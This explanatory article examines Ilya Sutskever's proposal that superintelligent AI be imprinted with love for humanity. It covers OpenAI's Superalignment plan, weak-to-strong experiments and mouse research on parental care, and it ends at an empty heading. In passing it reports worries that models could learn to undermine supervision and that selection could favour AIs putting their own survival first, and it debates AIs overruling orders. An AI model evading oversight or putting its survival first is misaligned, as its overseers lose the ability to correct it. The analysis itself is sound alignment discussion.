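# Ilya Sutskever's proposal to imprint AGI with love for humanity

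## What did Sutskever propose?

In 2022 and 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should care about people the way parents care about their children. He said its makers would have to instill that feeling before the AI became too capable for anyone to understand.

By 2023 Sutskever had spent two decades working on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI. As a graduate student at the University of Toronto he worked under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier software. Google then hired him, and in 2015 he left to co-found OpenAI. According to *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he played a key part there in developing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image generator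 DALL-E. In July 2023 he became co-lead of OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI smarter than people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual tasks a person can do, while superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Sutskever made this distinction in a July 2023 interview with Sven Strohband, describing an AGI as "kind of like a co-worker" and superintelligence as "something far more capable than that". *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* gives an edited transcript of the interview. He did not always keep to the distinction. Several of his remarks about love mention AGI, although his reasons for wanting AI to love humanity apply mainly to superintelligence.

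Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity want. Makers and humanity can want different things, and much of Sutskever's proposal depends on the choice between them. "Love" here means intrinsic care, which is concern for someone's welfare for its own sake rather than as a means to reward or approval. For example, a nurse who is kind only while the supervisor is on the ward does not love the patients in this sense.

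### The statements of 2022 and 2023

On 15 September 2022, Sutskever polled his Twitter followers on which was the better goal for AGI developers: a "deeply obedient" superintelligence that "faithfully does what it's asked by its creators", or one that "truly deeply loves humanity". The poll does not show which he preferred. Futurism, a technology news site, took him to be wondering whether people should treat superintelligences like pets or the other way around.

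His preference is clearer in *Heard It Through the AI*, a profile that his old university published in U of T Magazine on 28 September 2022. It reports that he hoped to grow an AI at OpenAI that "loves humanity", and describes the company's mission of ensuring that AI "benefits all of humanity" as a more pedestrian way of putting this. Those are different aims, because a tool can benefit people without caring about them. Sutskever also told the magazine that about a third of OpenAI's staff were making sure that its AI did "what it's asked to do", almost the exact wording of the obedience option in his poll. For the image generator DALL-E 2, this meant removing a wide range of content from the training data to limit violent, sexual or hateful pictures. So OpenAI's safety work in 2022 was closer to obedience, while Sutskever hoped that later systems would love humanity.

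His Twitter biography named the same hope. Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a machine-translated reprint of a later interview, gives the line as "towards a plurality of humanity loving AGIs". An undated web note, *to work towards a plurality of humanity-loving AGIs*, has nearly the same words. "Plurality" implies that he expected many such systems rather than one. The writer Nabeel Qureshi, working from memory or notes, quotes an undated tweet in which Sutskever says the long-term goal is AGI that "loves people the way parents love their children". Qureshi describes Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, which places the tweet in his years there.

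Most of what Sutskever said on the subject comes from two magazine interviews in the autumn of 2023. In September, TIME profiled him for its list of the most influential people in AI. He told the magazine that AI systems would become much smarter than people, and that by then "it is absolutely critical that the imprinting is very strong", so that they "feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies".

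The second is Will Douglas Heaven's interview in *MIT Technology Review*, dated 26 October 2023. Heaven wrote that Sutskever already had an example in mind for the safeguards he hoped to build: a machine that would see people the way parents see their children. A forum comment by kromem (2023) reproduces the passage, in which Sutskever calls this "the gold standard" and explains, "It is a generally true statement that people really care about children." Here he uses the comparison as a goal for engineers. In *TIME* he also used it as evidence that they could succeed, which is a separate and more doubtful claim.

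A week later, on 2 November, the podcast *No Priors* released an episode with Sutskever whose show notes list a segment called "Creating Pro Human AI" at about minute 33. "Pro-human" is a looser term than "love", since someone can favor a group without caring much for anyone in it. By the time of Dwarkesh Podcast's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever had widened what the AI should care about from humanity to sentient life.

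### What "imprinting" means

In biology, imprinting is the rapid early attachment of a young animal to a parent. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s with greylag geese. In the hours after hatching, a gosling attaches itself to the first suitable moving thing it sees and follows it from then on. Several broods followed Lorenz. The weak animal attaches to the strong one, which protects it.

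Sutskever reversed the direction of attachment, so that the strong party attaches to the weak one and protects it. He kept the timing from biology, in which the attachment forms early and lasts. In his proposal, the AI is a newcomer, like the gosling, but will end up powerful, like the goose.

Sutskever also used "imprinting" in two senses in his TIME interview. When he asked "How does this imprinting work?", he meant whatever makes human parents care about a baby. When he said the imprinting must be very strong, he meant something engineers would do to a machine. Explaining the first is a task for biologists and psychologists. Their explanation might help with the second, but engineers would still have to work out how to train a network.

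"Very strong" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the care is hard to erase, so that it survives as the system keeps learning and growing, or that it is hard to outweigh when it conflicts with the system's other goals. Hinton, who has made a similar proposal based on a mother and her infant, asked for the second in November 2025: "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes this remark and turns it into the requirement that, however valuable the machine's own goals become, it must never be worth its while to cross the boundary that care sets. Sutskever presumably needed both kinds of strength, because the care would fail if later training eroded it or if a large enough gain outweighed it.

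### The reasoning

Sutskever did not lay out his argument in one place, but the pieces in his and his colleagues' statements fit together in four steps.

1. AI will outgrow human understanding. Sutskever's example for Heaven, as Wallstreetcn relates it, was AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In the second game its 37th move looked like a blunder to the commentators and turned out to be excellent. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight extended to everything.
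2. Human oversight then stops working. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, told Heaven that existing alignment methods "fundamentally assume that humans can reliably evaluate what AI systems are doing". Such methods reward good behavior and correct bad behavior, and a trainer who cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder does not know which to reward.
3. What the AI does will then depend on what the AI itself cares about. Nor can people count on it to be kind by default. In a *Guardian* film released on 2 November 2023, Sutskever compared the likely relationship to that between humans and animals. People are fond of animals, he said, but when they want a highway between two cities they do not ask the animals for permission.
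4. So the makers have to put the care in beforehand, while they can still judge the result.

The AlphaGo example supports the first step better than the second. Nobody understood move 37 when the program played it, but Go has a final score, so people could still judge the program by whether it won. The argument needs cases where the results come too late for people to correct mistakes, or where people can't judge the results either. A superintelligence with great power over the world would plausibly produce such cases, but the AlphaGo example doesn't show that it would.

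There is another gap between steps two and three. Even if people cannot check a system unaided, they might be able to check it with help from other AI systems, which is what the Superalignment team tried to do. The argument fully supports Sutskever's conclusion only if such help fails or stops being enough.

The fourth step requires a period when the AI is advanced enough to have something that can properly be called care, but still simple enough for its makers to tell whether they succeeded. Whatever they instill must then persist as the system becomes far more capable than anything they examined. In his statements, Sutskever gives no reason to expect that such a period will exist, apart from the example of parents.

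### Love or obedience

Those four steps give no reason to prefer love to obedience. An obedient superintelligence would also do things nobody understood, and its makers would also have to instill obedience early and make it last. The argument for love needs another premise, and Sutskever supplied one in the July 2023 interview, where he named three challenges.

The first challenge was alignment as a scientific problem. He compared it to building a nuclear reactor that will not melt down even in an earthquake or when somebody drives a truck into it. The second concerned the people in charge: "if you have superintelligences controlled by people, who knows what's going to happen". A perfectly obedient machine would solve the first problem but make the second worse, because it would carry out a tyrant's wishes as faithfully as anyone else's. The poll reflects the same worry. Its obedient AI does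 what "its creators" ask, while its loving AI loves humanity, so the two options differ in whom the AI serves as well as in how. In the interview, Sutskever hoped that the superintelligence itself would help people with the second challenge. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* concludes that he was not aiming for a system that people could align to arbitrary goals, which seems right.

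Obedience has a second weakness if his forecast is correct. People who cannot understand what a system is doing cannot foresee the results of their orders, so even well-meant orders may turn out badly. A system that cared about those people would have reason to warn them or refuse.

Obedience does leave people the final decision. They can call off a plan they dislike, even one the AI considers good for them, and nobody has to get a theory of human welfare right in advance. Love doesn't guarantee this. Loving parents take matches away from a two-year-old however loudly the child objects. An AI that loved humanity like this might decide that people would be better off without alcohol, mountaineering, or war, and act on that. Some people would welcome parts of that program, but those who objected would have no way to stop it, and their objections would not show that the AI had failed to love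 them.

One answer is to ask an AI for more than care. *Machine Love* (2023), a paper on what love could mean for machine learning, borrows an account of love with four parts: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. Care is "active concern for the life and the growth" of the loved one. Respect is wanting that person to grow for their own sake and "in their own ways". An AI with both care and respect would let people make many choices it thought poor. But the more it deferred to what people said they wanted, the closer it would come to obeying them, and someone would again have to decide whose wishes count. A designer might also want some of each of the poll's two alternatives, such as an AI that cares about people and still lets them switch it off.

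The third challenge on Sutskever's July list was natural selection, meaning that the world keeps changing even after people have solved the other two. In the *Guardian* film he warned that, unless developers get the desires of the first AGIs right, selection will favor systems that put their own survival first. This warning is relevant to the "plurality" in his Twitter biography, because if many AGIs compete, those that spend effort on human welfare may be outcompeted by those that do not, and imprinting love on only some of them would not solve the problem. In July he suggested a different remedy, that people might become part AI themselves.

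### What is missing

The proposal lacks a definition of love, a training method and a test.

Sutskever spoke variously of loving "humanity" and "people" and of feelings toward "us". These imply different actions when people's interests conflict, or when the welfare of people now alive competes with that of later generations. He also left open whether the AI must feel anything. In February 2022 he tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", yet seven months later he told U of T Magazine that self-aware AI was "an unlikely scenario". The definition of intrinsic care given above avoids this question because it depends on what the AI is ultimately concerned with, not on whether it has experiences. However, Sutskever never said that this was what he meant by "love".

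Sutskever did not specify what training data to use, what behavior to reward or at what stage of training the imprinting should happen. TIME presents the method as a question. According to Wallstreetcn, he told Heaven that the work on superintelligence was only beginning. Hinton's version had got little further two years later. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* records that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether anyone had started work on it, he replied "Not really".

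Sutskever offered no way to distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that has learned that caring behavior earns approval. The two will act alike for as long as approval depends on that behavior. The lack of a test matters most for the fourth step of the argument, in which the makers judge their work while they still can.

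## How did the idea fare at OpenAI and at Safe Superintelligence?

In 2023, while Sutskever was giving interviews about imprinting AGI with love for humanity, he was also leading a well-funded research team at OpenAI whose plan had a different focus.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), which Sutskever and Jan Leike signed, announced a team that the two would lead. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. A solution would need enough evidence to convince other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

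The first goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then run it on vast computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To get that far, the team needed a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, and it hoped other AI systems could help judge them. It also wanted to automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them.

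Sutskever's argument requires a period when an AI is advanced enough to matter and people can still check it. This plan placed that period roughly when AI reached human level. According to a footnote in the announcement, one risk was that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was then also working at OpenAI, raised another objection in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025). He argued that there would be no clear gap between the arrival of AIs that are expert researchers and the wide use of powerful AI. AI abilities improve unevenly, so he expected that by the time an AI was a superb safety researcher, companies would already have put similar systems into jobs where they could do great harm. Barak also doubted that a single discovery could solve the problem. Finding a flaw in a program, for instance,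 helps little unless somebody has already built a way to send out secure updates.

OpenAI stated the problem as how to make systems much smarter than people "follow human intent". That is close to the obedience option in Sutskever's 2022 poll. A system can follow people's intent without caring about them, and the announcement doesn't mention care or love. The two aims are compatible, since an automated researcher could study both how to make an AI care about people and how to make one comply. But they have different criteria for success. A superintelligence that refused a cruel order from its makers would fail to follow their intent, though it might be doing exactly what Sutskever hoped for.

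His interview with Sven Strohband, released on 17 July, was closer to the announcement in one respect, since he used a comparison with a nuclear reactor to present alignment as containing the system's power. He also wanted an international organization to set standards for systems far beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But he went further than the announcement when he said that a superintelligence that understood reality better than people do could "help us solve the challenges that it creates", including the danger from the people who control it. Unlike the automated researcher, which was supposed to help with a technical problem, this AI would help with politics, and for that it would need some concern for people other than its owners.

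*Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* calls the interview compatible with OpenAI's official documents but different in emphasis. A commenter on the transcript suggested that this was because most of the plan's technical content dated from before Sutskever became co-lead, but was not certain about the timing.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's main experiment addressed a problem that the plan and Sutskever's argument share, which is that people will have to train systems they cannot judge. Nobody could study this directly in 2023, because no such systems existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike were among the authors. For each task they did the following:

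1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do. This gave them a ceiling.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covered:

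PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as common sense, sentiment and ethics. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%.

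On chess puzzles, the students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It helped to go in small steps, with each model training a slightly larger one, which is roughly how the Superalignment plan was supposed to reach superintelligence. The same method helped only a little with language questions and not at all with the third task.

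The third task, reward modeling, is the closest of the three to real alignment work. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train a chatbot. On this task, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the students on the conversations, without labels showing which answers people preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that existing training methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

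The team also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their version of it. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to reproduce human mistakes. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the students had probably seen good human answers to similar questions in their training data, whereas no existing text contains superhuman answers. As a partial check on the second problem, the team had AlexNet, Sutskever's old network, label pictures for a newer network that had been trained without labels. The newer network still did much better than AlexNet.

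Later theoretical work supports the effect but ties it closely to the quality of the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how well a student can perform, and finds that they come mainly from the weak model and from what the training rewards. The paper also warns against training the student for too long, because it starts to fit its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen, and when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often began to fall before it had gone through the data once.

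These results concern the transfer of skill. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because the weak supervisor only has to draw out what the strong model already knows. A large language model plausibly knows a great deal about what is good for people, but it could know this without caring about them. A con man knows what his victims hope for and fear, and he could do well on a set of ethics questions. Nobody could calculate a PGR for love, because the ceiling would have to be a strong model that is known to care about people, and no one has such a model. If the results hold up, their more limited relevance to Sutskever's proposal is that an AI that did care about people could learn what they need even from trainers who explain it badly.

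### What happened at OpenAI afterwards

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike left the same week and criticized the company, writing on 17 May that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team, about ten months into its planned four years, and moved its remaining members into other groups.

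Talk of AI loving humanity continued at OpenAI without Sutskever. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted to use AI to poll billions of people about their values. An AI might learn from such a poll what people want, but making it care would be a separate task.

Barak rejected the goal itself. He wrote that alignment "is not about loving humanity; it’s about robust reasonable compliance". He wanted AI to follow detailed written rules and to interpret unclear ones as an ordinary person would. He argued that people trust doctors partly because doctors follow a professional code even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, preferred "lovingly reasonable robust compliance", so that an AI would not blindly help a user who was harming themselves. Barak thought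 that "reasonable" already covered this.

Barak acknowledged that his compliant AI would never overrule its chain of command as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Barak also accepted that somebody could write rules telling an AI to do as much harm as possible, but he thought humanity could survive even such a superintelligence. This is probably where he and Sutskever differ most. Obedience looks fairly safe if humanity can survive one malicious superintelligence, but otherwise an AI that would refuse orders to do harm is much more attractive.

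### Safe Superintelligence

On 19 June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In its founding statement SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It would advance its AI's abilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement doesn't define safety, list any values or describe a method.

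GZERO's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as meaning "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the usual name for content moderation at internet companies. The comparison goes back to his reactor analogy of the year before, and it fits containment better than love, since a reactor can be safe without caring about people. But he also told Bloomberg that month that he would like the system to be a force for good, and named liberty, democracy and freedom as values it might build on. These are political values, and an AI could respect everyone's liberty without caring whether they were happy, although it would be less likely to restrict people for their own good.

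By September he was saying, in The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), that SSI had found a different "mountain" to climb. He said that everything people knew about AI would change once they reached the top, and that the most important work on safe superintelligence would happen then. If he was right, methods for instilling care in present-day models may not work on the systems that need them.

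### From humanity to sentient life

In November 2025, Sutskever gave his fullest account of the idea since leaving OpenAI, in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI companies had fixed on the single big idea of AI that improves itself. He thought it would be better to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient life is everything that can feel, so it includes many animals and perhaps some machines.

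Sutskever thought it might be easier to build an AI that cares about sentient beings than one that cares only about people, since the AI "itself will be sentient". He thought people feel empathy, even for animals, because they model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. An AI that could feel might likewise come to care about other beings that feel.

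Both parts of this argument are weak. Sutskever gave no grounds for expecting the AI to be sentient, and if it isn't, the rest of the argument has little support. And understanding another mind by analogy with one's own doesn't always lead to kindness. A poker player imagines how he would feel holding his opponent's cards in order to take the opponent's money. Human empathy for animals is also an awkward example for Sutskever, who admitted to Patel that it may not be big enough. In footage that the *Guardian* released in 2023, he had used people's treatment of animals to illustrate what could go wrong between AI and humanity.

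Patel raised a different objection, that even if the plan worked, most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. There might be trillions and later quadrillions of them, so people would be a very small fraction of the beings the AI cared about. He said that caring about sentient beings may not be the best criterion if the goal is for humans to keep some control over the future.

The numbers also matter for human welfare. Suppose there are 10 billion people and 10 trillion sentient AIs, and a superintelligence gives equal weight to each. It would approve a policy that benefits every AI by one unit and harms every person by 500 units, because the policy would produce 10 trillion units of good and 5 trillion of harm. A superintelligence could instead refuse to sacrifice a few for the many, or it could care more about some beings than others, as parents do when they love their own children far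 more than strangers. An AI that was partial to people in this way would keep protecting them however many AIs there were. Sutskever gave up this partiality, which would have answered Patel, when he widened the target to all sentient life.

Sutskever largely conceded the point. "It's possible it's not the best criterion," he said, but he thought it had merit and belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to use when the time came. Later in the conversation he was even less specific, hoping that the first real superintelligence would "somehow care for sentient life, care for people, democratic", or some combination of these. So by the end of 2025 he was more certain that a superintelligence should care for others than about who those others should be.

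He also wanted protection in case the care went wrong. He said it would be "materially helpful" if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, perhaps through an agreement, though he did not know how. A year later his old company took up a similar idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the companies that build AI to agree on how capable a superintelligence may become, and to have safeguards ready before each increase. The advantage of a cap agreed in advance over other forms of control is that people can apply it before they build a system they can't restrain.

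Sutskever expected several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. If the first several cared about humanity or about sentient life, he thought things could go well "at least for quite some time", but he did not claim that this would settle what happened in the long run. One possibility he considered was to give every person an AI that would obey them, earn money for them and argue for them in politics. Because everyone would have one, the AIs' obedience would not make anyone a tyrant. But he feared that people would end up reading the AI's reports and telling it to keep going, instead of taking part in their own affairs. His alternative was still for people to become part AI, though he admitted that he didn't like it.

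He also changed his mind about secrecy. When he founded SSI, he had said it would release nothing before superintelligence. He now thought it more important to deploy AI "incrementally and in advance", because people, including most who work on AI, cannot imagine a very powerful system until they see one. He said this might change SSI's plans. Patel pointed out that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found the faults and fixed them.

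Gradual deployment would give the makers more chances to notice that an AI doesn't care about people. It would also make the imprinting harder, because care instilled before release would have to survive everything the AI learned afterward. Sutskever planned to deploy a superintelligence that he compared to a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it.

He hinted at how SSI might deal with this. He said alignment is difficult partly because an AI's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile. He suspected that both were cases of poor generalization, meaning that the system doesn't reliably apply what it has learned to new situations. He thinks people generalize far better than current models. SSI was investigating ideas about this, but he would not describe them. Better generalization would help with durability if the AI had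 learned to care in the first place, but if it had learned to seek approval instead, it would carry that over just as reliably.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI, and that SSI expected to have ten times its computing power within a year. By late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI had raised $7 billion and investors were hinting that its first model was close. But the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), noted on 26 August that SSI had published no research in the two years since its founding. It had therefore published no method for making an AI care about sentient life, or about people.

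## Does parental love show that it can be done?

SSI has published no method, so the best evidence that a superintelligence could love people is still the example Sutskever used in his 2023 interviews. Parents love their babies, and the argument from this goes roughly as follows:

1. A baby is far weaker and less intelligent than its parents.
2. Parents reliably act for its good, even at great cost to themselves.
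3. Therefore a powerful mind can serve a much weaker one.

Parental love proves that a mind can love and care for someone weaker, since even one good parent is enough to show this. But Sutskever also needs to show that the weaker party can create such a mind, and parental love doesn't support that. Babies don't design their mothers. Natural selection shaped a mother's disposition to love her baby long before either of them was alive. Under Sutskever's proposal, humans would have to create that disposition in AGI themselves and then depend on it.

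Parental love is still some evidence that AGI could be imprinted with love for humanity, just as birds gave inventors a reason to think that heavy things could fly, though not a design for an airplane. Whether engineers can learn more than that from parental love depends on why it exists and how it works.

### Why evolution produced it

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if helping is costly, because the relatives may carry the same gene. It spreads when

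rB > C

Here r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the benefit to the animal that is helped, and C is the cost to the helper. Biologists measure both B and C in expected offspring. Between parent and child r is 0.5, so selection favors helping only when the child's benefit is more than twice the parent's cost. Suppose a mother who defends her pup from a fox has 0.2 fewer future offspring on average. If her defense raises the pup's expected offspring by 0.5, rB is 0.25, which is greater than C, and selection favors defending the pup. If the gain is only 0.3, rB is 0.15, which is less than C, and selection favors running away.

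So the care that evolution produced is conditional. According to Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, selection favors care when it adds more to an animal's lifetime fitness than other uses of its time and energy. Male mammals, which neither carry the young nor produce milk, help raise them in only 3–5% of species.

An AI has no genes in common with people, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect it to sacrifice anything to help them. Something other than kinship would have to lead it to do so. The obvious candidate is training, in which developers reward some behavior and adjust the network to produce more of it. But a person rating an AI's answers rewards what looks caring at the time, whereas natural selection favored care that kept young alive. A mother who only looked attentive lost more of her young, and her genes became rarer. To copy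 evolution more closely, developers would have to reward an AI for how people's lives actually turned out, which could take decades to measure.

Dog breeding is a better precedent in one respect, because people deliberately bred another species to be fond of them. However, the breeders were smarter than the dogs, had thousands of years, and could stop breeding from any dog that bit.

### How the imprinting works in mice

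Studies of mice partly answer Sutskever's question to TIME, "How does this imprinting work?" Mice are useful for studying care because the same animal can start and stop providing it. A virgin male usually attacks pups. About three weeks after mating, when his own pups are due, he stops attacking and looks after them until they are weaned.

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (2014), Wu, Autry and colleagues looked for the brain cells responsible for parental care. They tracked a gene that becomes active in neurons that have recently fired. After contact with pups, the gene was active in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain, in mothers, fathers and virgin females that cared for pups, but not in virgin males. Between a third and nearly half of the active cells made galanin, a signaling molecule, so the researchers tested the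 galanin cells in two ways.

The researchers first killed these cells in male mice, using a virus that made only these cells produce a toxin. Of the 14 males that lost more than half of the cells, 2 cared for pups three weeks after mating. In comparison, 9 of 12 littermates did so after getting the same injection but lacking an added gene that the virus needs to make the toxin. The males that lost the cells still moved normally and fought other males. Killing a different type of cell in the same region had no effect on parenting.

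The researchers made the galanin cells of virgin males sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fiber whenever a male touched a pup. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but the light prevented an attack in 16 of 18. Under the light, they also began to groom the pups but showed no other parental behavior. Fathers groomed more under the light but spent less time crouched over their young.

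These results are encouraging for Sutskever because a small, identifiable part of a brain has a large effect on whether an animal cares for its young. But the researchers were operating a system that evolution had already built. In another experiment, they disabled the organ that detects certain scents, and many virgin males then cared for pups without any light stimulation. The males must therefore already have had circuits for care, which a new neural network does not have.

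Jamieson and Kohl describe a network spread over many brain regions rather than a single center for parenting. Rats will press a lever to get at pups, sometimes more often than for cocaine, which suggests that they want the pups and aren't just acting on reflex. Hormones prepare the network during pregnancy, but experience can too. Virgin females that spend enough time with pups start to care for them, even without ovaries or a pituitary gland. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) found that male hormones alter preoptic neurons involved in care so that they promote attacks on pups instead.

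The closest parallel in this research to Sutskever's reversed imprinting is in sheep. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb in the first hours after birth. When researchers numbed part of the ewe's amygdala during those hours, she later had trouble recognizing her lamb's smell. This attachment of the strong to the weak forms early and lasts, but it only determines which lamb the ewe will care for. Her readiness to care for a lamb comes from her genes and her pregnancy. Engineers would have to give an AGI the readiness to care as well as direct that care toward humans.

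The imprinted love would also have to be permanent. Mouse fathers can stop caring for their pups at weaning because the pups no longer need them. People living alongside a superintelligence would always need its goodwill, and would probably need it more as the superintelligence grew more powerful.

### How can a genome point to an idea?

A mouse pup has a smell and a cry, and it's easy to imagine genes connecting the cells that detect them to the cells that drive care. Human parents also want their children to have good friends and a fair trial, which no sense organ detects. In 2025 Sutskever discussed with Patel the general problem of how genes could specify such desires, using social standing as his example. The brain has to do a lot of processing to work out a person's standing, yet nearly everyone cares about it, including people with severe emotional problems. Sutskever thinks this desire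 is innate and evolved recently, and he finds it mysterious that a genome could specify it.

Sutskever offered one guess and then rejected it. Brain regions sit in roughly the same place in everyone, so the genome might encode a location and an instruction to care about whatever activates it. Patel objected that other senses take over the visual area in people born blind, and he doubted that these people lose the desires that normally rely on visual cues. Sutskever gave a stronger counterexample. Some children have half of their brain removed, and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half. If the genome relied on fixed locations, these children should lose some of their social desires.

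Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, has an account that avoids this difficulty. In the forum discussion *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status*, he argues that the genome doesn't need to contain the idea of status. For example, a boy named Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star, but he may never connect the two. An innate system deep in his brain marks each imagined future as desirable, and the rest of his brain works out how to get there.

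Byrnes calls one such drive "Approval Reward". It makes people feel good when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about them. He suggests that it can work because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the learned concept "happy", so circuits that respond to one's own feelings can also respond to another person's. The drive starts with face-to-face contact and spreads to similar situations, such as praise from strangers online.

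This resembles Sutskever's idea that empathy comes from modeling others with the circuits people use for themselves, but it adds a reward for being liked. An AI with only this drive would want people's approval rather than care about them for their own sake. The same overlap between modeling oneself and modeling others might also make another person's happiness rewarding in itself, which would be much closer to love.

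Byrnes calls his main account of social instincts a sketch, and he isn't sure whether Approval Reward produces a desire for status or something that only overlaps with it. He also says the mechanism works only for certain social matters and can't attach a drive to just any concept. He doesn't expect AI to get such drives by default, and in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* he discusses why people should expect a ruthless superintelligence.

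Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that so little is known because AI researchers, who have largely mastered network design and learning rules, have barely explored which signals should drive learning. Evolution probably built many specialized signals into the brain. If so, copying parental love means finding the right ones, and biologists have not yet listed these signals even for mice.

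### Rare failures and competing aims

Parents are reliable by ordinary standards, but some fail. The US Department of Health and Human Services counted about 546,000 victims of child abuse and neglect in fiscal year 2023, or 7.4 per 1,000 children. The count includes only cases that came to the authorities' attention.

A failure rate that society can survive among parents might be disastrous among superintelligences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 such systems and each independently has a 1% chance of not caring about people. The chance that all of them care is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one doesn't. To bring this down to 1%, each system's chance of failure would have to be about one in 10,000.

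Real failures probably wouldn't be independent. Many of the systems might be copies of one model or products of the same training, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. That would make it less likely that any system fails, but a failure would leave no caring systems to restrain the uncaring ones. Relatives or a court can take a child away from a cruel parent, and people would need some similar protection from uncaring systems.

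People can also care about others and still put other goals first. Sutskever gave an example in the *Guardian* film: people love animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. A superintelligence could be fond of people in the same way and still build its data centers where they live.

Parental care also competes with other drives. When researchers starve virgin female mice, or switch on the neurons that produce hunger, the mice may neglect pups or attack them. Stress has similar effects. But Jamieson and Kohl also report that starvation doesn't make virgin females attack pups if they have had enough earlier contact with them. And a mouse mother facing a threat will run toward an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. So experience and motherhood can both make care harder to outweigh, which is part of what Sutskever's "very strong" imprinting would require.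 Perhaps practice at caring under pressure would do something similar for an AI, though the findings in mice don't guarantee it.

### Does training produce the drives it selects for?

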